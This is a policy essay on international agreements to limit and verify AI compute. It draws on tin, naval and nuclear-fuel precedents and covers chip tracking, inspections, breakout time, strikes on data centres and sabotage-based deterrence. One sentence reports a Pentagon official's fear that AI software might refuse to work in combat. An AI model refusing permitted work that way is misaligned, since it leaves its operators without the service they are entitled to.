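The price stayed within the band about 70% of the time in the first 23 years. The United States may have been partly responsible. By 1955 it had a strategic stockpile of 350,000 tonnes, equal to two years of world consumption, and it later sold from that stockpile mostly when prices were high. Mallory cites a 1976 study that found the council's own stock was too small to have more than a minor influence.

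In 1981 a recession cut tin consumption to 85% of production, but the International Tin Council raised its price band anyway. It then had to buy nearly 61,000 tonnes between 1982 and 1984, about a third of a year's world consumption. Members also cut their exports by almost 40%. Brazil, which had never joined, increased its exports by more than half in 1984 and supplied over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about as much as Brazil did. By then, Bolivia and the United States had left the agreement.

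The council was also exposed to exchange rates. It set its price band in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the dollar, but had borrowed mostly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor in pounds rose from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound recovered that spring, the price of tin in London fell, and so did the value of the tin the council had pledged to its banks. The banks asked for more security, which the council did not have. Canada and others wanted a lower floor, but Malaysia had enough votes to block one.

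On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council's buffer stock manager told the London Metal Exchange that it had run out of money. The council owed £900 million to banks and brokers. Its 22 member states, including Britain, West Germany and Japan, refused to pay, and the courts agreed that they were not liable. The creditors settled in 1989 for a fraction of their claims. The tin agreement had not specified who would cover trading debts, and many lenders had assumed that governments would.

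*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production. That control would be easier to achieve for compute than it was for tin, because Huawei's separate supply chain is still small and short of memory, whereas Brazil needed only good ore and low costs to expand. But a strict limit would raise the price of chips and give outsiders the same reason to expand that Brazil had. After the tin agreement collapsed, exporters tried to restrict supply among themselves. Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* found that sales from Brazil and China did much to defeat that attempt.

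A buffer stock would be a bad way to steady the price of compute. The tin council's metal was still usable when the council failed, but an agency that bought surplus chips to support their price would hold a stock that newer chips were making obsolete. It could probably never sell those chips at the top of its price band.

### Battleships: a ratio that held for 14 years

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The official text, published by FCDO (1924), Britain's foreign ministry, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. For the three largest navies:

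525,000 : 525,000 : 315,000 = 5 : 5 : 3.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons. Under its limits on total tonnage, the United States could have 15 ships of that size and Japan nine. The signatories gave up their building programmes and, with a few exceptions, built no capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.

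The negotiators reached agreement by trading exceptions. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. In return, the Americans could finish two ships that were more than 90% complete, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site. Governments could bargain this way because they all knew which ships existed and roughly what each was worth.

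Japan accepted the lower ratio of 60% because it expected to do worse without a treaty. It had 55% as many capital ships as the United States but only 18% of its GDP, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. The agreed ratio was therefore better than its existing position, and far better than it could expect from a building race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, which made the lower ratio safer for Japan.

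China is in nearly the opposite position on compute. By Epoch AI's broader estimate, it has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its economy is well over half as large. A freeze at current shares would lock in a gap that China has reason to think it can narrow. China would probably want a ratio much closer to equality, or something valuable in exchange, such as a dependable supply of chips.

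The navies soon began competing in ships that the treaty limited less strictly. The treaty restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not how many a country could have, so the powers built cruisers up to those size and gun limits. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count towards the carrier limits, and Japan began building one, the *Ryūjō*, in 1929. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, counted these smaller carriers and limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies.

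Compute treaties could fail in the same way. MIRI's proposed ceiling would limit the size of each training run but not the number of runs, much as the naval treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. The naval negotiators limited battleships most strictly, but by the Second World War carriers mattered more. Inference, which MIRI would leave mostly unrestricted, could likewise become more important than training.

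Replacement would also be much harder to manage for chips than it was for battleships. A new 35,000-ton battleship was better than an old one, but a navy could replace each ship only after 20 years, whereas data centres replace leading chips after about four years. Newer chips do more inference at the same arithmetic speed, so a country could stay within a limit on total processing performance and still greatly increase the work it could do.

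Officers in Japan's "big navy" faction had opposed the ratio from the start, and their influence grew. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of over 60,000 tons. The other signatories had time to respond, because such a ship took about four years to build. The quarterly supply of new computing power is now growing 2.5-fold a year, so under a compute agreement with two years' notice it could grow sixfold before the limits expired.

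### Nuclear fuel: a guarantee that nobody has used

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A plant that makes this fuel can also make material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tries to give countries less reason to build such plants. It owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of this uranium in Kazakhstan and describes the reserve as a "mechanism of last resort" for members that can't get fuel on the market or through any other arrangement.

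A country that buys from the IAEA's fuel bank must have a full inspection agreement with the agency. It does not have to give up its right to make fuel, and the bank must not distort the commercial market, according to an IAEA factsheet (2017). Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* reports that donors including the United States, the European Union and Kuwait gave $150 million to set up the bank and run it for 20 years.

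The bank opened in 2019. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports, citing the host plant, that nobody had yet asked for any of the fuel. The lack of requests does not mean the bank has failed, since a supplier of last resort should rarely be needed. But it is hard to find evidence that any country gave up an enrichment plant because of the bank. Countries could usually buy fuel commercially, and Enerdata lists two other guarantees, a Russian reserve at Angarsk and a British promise of supply.

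Unlike the fuel bank, a compute bank that offered chips or rented capacity in return for inspections would face more demand than it could meet. Chips are scarce, and governments often refuse to let companies sell them, so countries would apply immediately. At New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the fuel bank's whole 20-year budget would buy only 3,000 H100-equivalents.

It would also be harder to say how much compute is enough. A reactor needs a known amount of fuel, and extra fuel does not make it more powerful. A state that worries about falling behind in AI wants as much compute as its rivals have, so a modest guarantee would not persuade it to stop building. The offer might work better for countries that mainly want AI for hospitals, schools and businesses, and would otherwise spend heavily on data centres for fear of losing access.

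Even those countries would have to believe that the supply would continue in a dispute. The IAEA owns its uranium, so the companies that sold it can't take it back. Countries that rent compute have no such assurance. The nearest equivalent would be a data centre owned by an international agency in a neutral country, with chips that the US government had licensed in advance for users it might later want to cut off.

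## Counting chips and checking compliance

In 1922 the naval powers could count one another's battleships in harbour. AI chips are harder to count and monitor, because thousands fit in one building and outsiders cannot see what they are running. A government that agrees to a quota, a shared reserve or a training ceiling needs to know how many chips the other side has, where they are and what they are used for.

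Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, finding existing chips that owners have not declared, and making sure declared sites obey the rules. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because small data centres are much harder to find than large ones. Small sites also matter more each year, since better algorithms let developers get the same result with fewer chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

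Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus on monitoring declared sites. But if the search for undeclared sites fails, inspectors will be monitoring only the chips that a government chooses to show them.

### What the public counts leave out

Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. It traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It assigned another 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners.

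A chip's owner may keep it anywhere. In a separate search for large data centres, Epoch AI identified sites that hold only 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The search covered only sites big enough to confirm from public sources, so a government with access to company records should be able to locate a much larger share.

The count is inferred from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. A chip can therefore enter the count weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The count excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not sold.

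In early January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total at just over 15 million H100 equivalents, a quarter below the later figure for the end of 2025. If the stock has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have, it was around 50 million by December 2026.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could compare each factory's output with the chips that arrive at data centres, using a chain of custody in which every company that handles a chip records where it came from and where it went. Companies already keep most of these records for business reasons. Rival states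 would also want inspectors or cameras in the factories, in case the records were false.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. But Huawei's chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain, so inspectors could track them only with Beijing's help.

A registry would continue tracking chips after delivery. Owners would report each chip's identity and location to a central regulator and update the entry when they sold it. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. CNAS (2025) proposed a limited American version, in which BIS would use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner.

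Owners might report a false location, so researchers have developed a way for chips to give evidence of where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which developers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out the Chinese mainland. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

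The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of that key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state that possesses them. However, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September that signals would cost less than the alternatives, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports.

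### Finding chips that nobody has declared

Satellites are the natural first tool for a search because they need no permission from the country below. Analysts recognise data centres in the images mainly by their cooling equipment. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four smaller ones. Small data centres are hard to identify because their cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. However, four sites are too few to establish a firm size limit for detection, and intelligence agencies may do better.

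The limit is on power, so each more efficient generation of chips puts more compute below it.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit a thousand large sites, but not the millions of businesses that use as much power as a small data centre.

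Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on the ceiling set for training runs. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about three days, but would need about four years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Satellites could therefore help enforce a ceiling near the frontier, but they would be a poor check on one as low as MIRI's.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a state hiding a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They expect researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and the true maximum is probably much lower. A million H100-equivalents would need more power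 than Amazon's New Carlisle site, which is already too conspicuous to pass for an ordinary commercial building.

Police and journalists may have found less than half of the AI computing power smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in indictments and press investigations to have been smuggled by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total that reached China is more than twice that, at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

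That result depends on a guess about how much diversion is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second estimate, which uses the number of dealers in China and how much each sells, gives a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of diversion. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both ranges are wide.

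According to Infobae, Nvidia has called the diversion of its chips "a drop in the ocean" compared with what China already has. The 660,000 chips would be about 3% of the world's compute but a third of China's. An agreement that fixed the two countries' shares of compute could easily be off by that much if it relied on sales records.

Investigators can find missing chips by comparing a company's imports with inspections of its sites. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation in the United States, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspections found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model is also consistent with none having gone there. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* notes that Megaspeed denies the allegations.

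Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how well a treaty would work. Dealers in China can sell restricted chips openly because doing so breaks no Chinese law, but a treaty would require Beijing to stop them. On the other hand, a government hiding its own chips would have far more money than a smuggler and could operate in far greater secrecy.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to verify an agreement. The three that states could use soonest are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. All three have precedents and need no new technology. Nobody knows how often they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

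The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports of chip smuggling (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The offer might tempt an employee of a server company, but an engineer on a secret military project in China would take a much bigger risk by reporting.

### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors at a declared site would start by counting chips. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, checking 60 serial numbers at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Cameras and jointly guarded gates would then stop anyone from moving chips between visits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring at missile factories.

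Learning what the chips are doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart describe an approach called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors verify as many chip-hours as they can. The site passes if the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden training run. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The table shows how much of a year's work inspectors would have to verify.

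| Site | Chip-hours in a year | To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | To rule out a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 88 million | Over 99% | None: the site is too small |
| 700,000 H100-equivalents | 6.1 billion | About 99.99% | About 94% |

Nobody has shown that inspectors could verify 99.99% of the work at a large data centre. At New Carlisle, the forbidden run would take one hour. Compute accounting works for a high ceiling, but a low ceiling would also need other safeguards.

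Inspectors could verify hours of chip use by measuring power and network traffic. A power meter can show whether chips are busy or off. An inspector could also watch a site run approved code, record its power use, and later check for departures from that pattern. A network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips, would reveal more, including more of the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design or identify suitable sensors and taps, and researchers have to work out how to interpret the readings when an operator may be trying to mislead them.

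Rerunning declared work gives stronger evidence. The operator hands over the code and data for a randomly chosen piece of a job, and a separate computer repeats it to check whether the results match. That computer must belong to a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such code in a tense future to that of nuclear weapons' locations. A model can also give slightly different results when it runs twice, so inspectors would have to distinguish those differences from false records.

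Features built into the chips might eventually replace some of the inspectors. Some chips can already check that they start up with approved software, and "Confidential Computing" on Nvidia's GPUs can let two parties run code they have both approved without either seeing the other's data. But companies designed these features to keep hackers out, and under a treaty they would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. China would also have to trust a feature designed in America, and its regulators have already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors.

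One alternative is a small security processor that sits beside the AI chip and is made to a design both sides have vetted. The two would share a case that would destroy the AI chip if anyone opened it. Engineers could add the processor to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

| Method | Ready now or soon | Still missing |
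|---|---|---|
| Production records | Makers' sales and shipping records | Joint monitoring of factories |
| Registry | Possible within a year | Owners' duty to report |
| Inspections | Counting within a year, guarded gates within two | Permission to enter |
| Location signals | Commercial tools | Keys that resist a state: two to four years |
| Power and network measurement | Ordinary meters | Vetted sensors and taps, and ways to interpret them |
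| Rerunning work | Methods on paper | A data centre both sides trust |
| Features in chips | Protection against hackers | Protection against the owner: one to five years |

Scher and Thiergart estimated these times in 2024, assuming the work would be funded. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that states could evade the technical methods until research made substantial progress.

If all of this fails, inspectors can switch the site off, which is the last resort that Koopmanschap and Barten count on. Shutdown is reliable, but an agreement that depended on it would cut off the hospitals, banks and businesses that the site serves.

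### Why training and inference are hard to tell apart

A training ceiling and an inference quota both require inspectors to know whether a chip is being used for training or inference. Chips perform much the same arithmetic for both. The two can differ in their power use and traffic, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise many of these differences if it accepted some loss of speed.

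The most useful difference between training and inference is that chips in a large training run must keep exchanging updates to the model's settings, while inference sends only text in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code.

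As an invented example, suppose a model has 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, and a pod's outside link carries 100 megabits a second. Sending one full update would take about 22 hours, and sending 10,000 would take about 25 years. The same link could carry 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, using about 3% of its capacity.

The limit would not stop a single pod from training a model. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, though a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 300 years. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, so the slow links would also block some harmless services. Researchers are also finding ways to train with less communication, which would force inspectors to tighten the limit.

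The line between training and inference is also blurring. Developers now improve models by having them attempt many problems and then adjusting them to favour the attempts that succeeded. Most of the computing in such a run can go into producing the attempts, which is technically inference. A treaty would have to specify whether this computing counts towards the training ceiling, and inspectors would need to know what the company did with the answers.

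An inference quota that exempts training, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes, would give every company short of allowances a reason to describe its inference as research. An inspector could dispute that description only by examining the company's code or customers. With a limit on total chip-hours or the number of chips, inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish inference from research, but the limit would restrict medical research as well as weapons design.

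### The first steps towards declaration

Malaysia plans to make data centres report their operators, locations, electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says the government expects to put a data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027. The reports would cover only chips under US export controls, so a data centre that used only Huawei chips would not have to declare them.

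The trade ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers in late November. Operators had never had to provide them, and many had promised their clients confidentiality. Some only rent out space and power and may not know who uses the chips, even though, under the new US rule on rented capacity, data centres are expected to check who owns their customers.

Malaysia could use electricity figures to spot an empty data center, but not to count the chips in a busy one. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its full rating. At those ratings, if cooling and other equipment use as much power as the chips, a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100. The minister has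 not said whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the sites.

The US Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last of the congressional leaders involved agreed to include it in the annual defence policy bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

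The committee's version gave the department up to a year and let it choose the mechanism. The options included "periodic on-site audits" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the good point that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The department could require this in its rules.

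The chip makers' trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track chips. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but soon supported it by announcing on 30 November that it would require all but the largest cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

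The tracking software estimates a chip's location from data sent by its server and from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably well under 1% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia will also inspect some sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties for customers who refuse.

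Officials can use location tracking to learn that a chip has gone missing, but not to stop it from working. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. That would make smuggled chips much less useful. It would also let Washington decide whether a foreign data centre could operate, which would give foreign customers another reason to buy from Huawei.

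The American measures apply to chips that leave the United States, but most of the world's AI compute is in the country. China would want to count the chips that stay there too, and it would have little reason to trust a tool that Nvidia runs and US officials audit. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments would check each other's enforcement.

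## Would these arrangements make conflict less likely?

Even a compute agreement that inspectors could check might not make war less likely. Nuclear strategists distinguish two kinds of stability. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) calls a crisis stable if neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to, and an arms race stable if that fear gives neither side a reason to build more or better weapons. For compute, the equivalents are less reason to strike first in a crisis and less reason to race for chips and models in peacetime.

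The two can conflict. If China spread its chips among many small, hidden sites, it would have less to fear from a surprise attack. But American officials could no longer count the chips, and might buy more of their own to be safe. Acton also accepts that the main causes of war are political. An agreement on compute would not settle the dispute over Taiwan, but it could affect what each government fears when a crisis there begins.

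### How limits and supplies could calm a rivalry

Governments that can't see what a rival is building tend to prepare for the worst. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. In her paper, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, while states are still guessing at one another's progress. Declared sites and a verified ceiling on training would reduce the guessing. If American inspectors knew where China's large clusters were and what they were running, Washington would have less reason to fear a sudden Chinese lead.

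Kreps also thinks that a fast, open race might be safer than a slow one, because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage's paper treats speed as the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. A ceiling that slowed development without making it more visible would help reduce this corner-cutting but could prolong the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

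A dependable supply of chips would give a state less reason to seize them or build its own industry. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan went to war partly to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. But chips are harder to capture than oil, because an army that took TSMC's factories intact would still need foreign machines, parts and engineers to run them.

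Mutual dependence could restrain both the United States and China. American companies rely on chips from Taiwan. *Data Centers at Risk*, from the American think tank FPRI, reports that China makes over 70% of the world's transformer steel and refines most rare earths. Data centres need both. A war would cut each country off from things it can't quickly replace. This restraint weakens as either side finds substitutes. If Huawei could supply all of China's AI chips, Beijing would lose less than Washington from a war that stopped production in Taiwan.

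### How they could backfire

Caps encourage that kind of substitution, and Beijing has already favoured Huawei over the H200s that Washington was willing to license.

Fixed national shares would lock in a ranking that the lower-ranked state might never accept as stable. Acton reports that much Chinese writing on nuclear strategy treats balance and symmetry as part of what stability means.

Emergency reserves could alarm a rival too, because a government that calls up civilian chips may be preparing for war. Acton notes a similar problem with nuclear alerts, which can make weapons harder to destroy but also send unintended signals. A call-up of 100,000 commercial chips would be less frightening than bombers leaving their bases, but a rival might not know whether the chips were being used to defend networks or plan an attack. Regular, announced exercises would make call-ups seem more routine,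 but a government could also use them to disguise a real call-up.

Rules that make chips easier to inspect can also make them easier to destroy. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would know the location of every sizeable cluster, and anyone planning a missile strike would know it too.

### When cheating pays

An agreement can calm a rivalry only if both states expect it to last. In the simplest case, cheating is unattractive when:

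chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which assesses a plan to deter dangerous AI projects, lists seven conditions for deterrence. These include that the penalty must be larger than the gain, that rivals must be able to monitor the forbidden step, and that they must be able and willing to carry out their threat.

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $10 billion to a state, and the state would lose $30 billion in trade and chip imports if inspectors caught it. (Both figures are invented.) With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $15 billion, so the state does better to comply. With a 25% chance, which is Epoch AI's median assumption for the share of chip diversion that is detected, the expected penalty is $7.5 billion, so the state gains more by cheating.

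The state will take greater risks if it expects more from leading in AI. Inspectors can offset some of this if they catch the run early enough for someone to stop it, because the cheater then pays the penalty and gains nothing. The condition becomes:

chance of detection × penalty > (1 − chance of detection) × gain.

The table shows the break-even chance of detection for a penalty of $30 billion.

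| Gain from cheating | If the state keeps the gain | If others stop the run in time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 33% | 25% |
| $20 billion | 67% | 40% |
| $30 billion | 100% | 50% |
| $100 billion | No chance is high enough | 77% |
| $1 trillion | No chance is high enough | 97% |

Even perfect inspections can't deter a state from cheating if it keeps what it gains and that gain exceeds the penalty. Suspicion also raises the perceived gain, because a state that believes its rival is already cheating will see a secret training run of its own as a way to avoid falling behind.

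Experts disagree about how much a lead in AI would be worth. James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not let its owner conquer or easily coerce a well-prepared nuclear power. A disarming first strike would have to work almost perfectly against submarines, decoys and mobile launchers, without a realistic test beforehand. If leaders accepted Fearon's argument, they would see less to gain from cheating, and ordinary sanctions might be enough to deter it. But Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong.

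### How quickly a state could break out

Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement. The term is familiar from nuclear diplomacy, where negotiators designed the 2015 deal with Iran to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

Suppose a state has 50,000 H100s in a declared data centre, the number that the abandoned US rule would have let a middle-tier country import. It secretly starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, the run would take:

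10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

If inspectors visited every 90 days, a two-month training run that began the day after a visit would finish a month before the next one. With monthly visits, other governments would have about four weeks before the run ended to confirm the evidence, agree on a response and carry it out. Continuous monitoring of power and network traffic might detect the run within days, leaving them most of the two months. Larger clusters would finish the run sooner, so governments would have much less time to respond.

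| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 2 months |
| 700,000 | 1 hour | 4 days |

A ban on chip sales would come too late, and most other sanctions would take longer than two months to hurt. A rival that wanted to stop the run would probably have to hack or bomb the site or cut its power, and waiting for proof might leave it too late to act. A short breakout time therefore weakens crisis stability as well as compliance.

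Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips one site may hold. If they also required slow links between pods of chips, a state would have to rewire the building before it could start a large run.

A finished model doesn't give a state an immediate military advantage either. Mueller assumes that economies, armed forces and governments would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. Rivals would have less time to respond if the model could find ways into their computer networks or speed up further AI research, because neither requires new factories or weapons.

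### Data centres as targets

Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, warned that states might physically attack data centres, but noted that this had no precedent. Six months later, on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

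Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, and several large banks reported disruptions.

Repairs were slow, and the sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that a second Bahrain site suffered damage in April. By September Amazon had run out of ways to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time. Iranian state-linked media claimed another strike in July, this time with cruise missiles, on Amazon's main Bahrain hub, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed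 Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon ran US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said the more sensitive government work stays in US-only facilities, but that the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making the Gulf's data centres dual-use. Iran could justify the attack by claiming the sites served the US military, and Amazon's customers could not disprove this.

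Armed forces that rely on AI give their enemies more reason to attack data centres. Ma reports that Palantir's AI software helped the United States and Israel strike thousands of targets in the first days of the war. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, later said he was alarmed that AI software might fail or refuse to work in the next such fight. If an army relies on a few data centres for much of its targeting, whoever destroys the other side's sites first gains an advantage, and the pressure to strike first makes a crisis unstable.

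The Gulf strikes are less useful as evidence about a peacetime race to lead in AI. Iran attacked commercial cloud sites during a war that had already begun, and said it did so because of their military work. A preventive attack on a rival's AI project would be a much bigger step, because it could start a war.

Construction of more than $100 billion in Gulf AI projects has mostly continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply. The Emirates is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Dispersal reduces what an enemy can gain from a first strike. In an earlier war, for example, Ukraine moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems when Russian missiles threatened its command centres, and kept operating with little disruption, according to FPRI.

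But dispersed chips are harder to count. If Amazon split New Carlisle's 700,000 H100-equivalents among 70 sites of 10,000, each would be close to the size at which software starts to miss data centres in satellite images.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the vulnerability of data centres could restrain states. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to use AI to dominate the others, rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, so a state that expected this response would have little reason to try. Rivals might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if nothing else worked.

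Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may arise by default, and that the threat alone could make states hold back. Supporters of MAIM want to make it safer by building data centres away from cities, agreeing on the stages of escalation, and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

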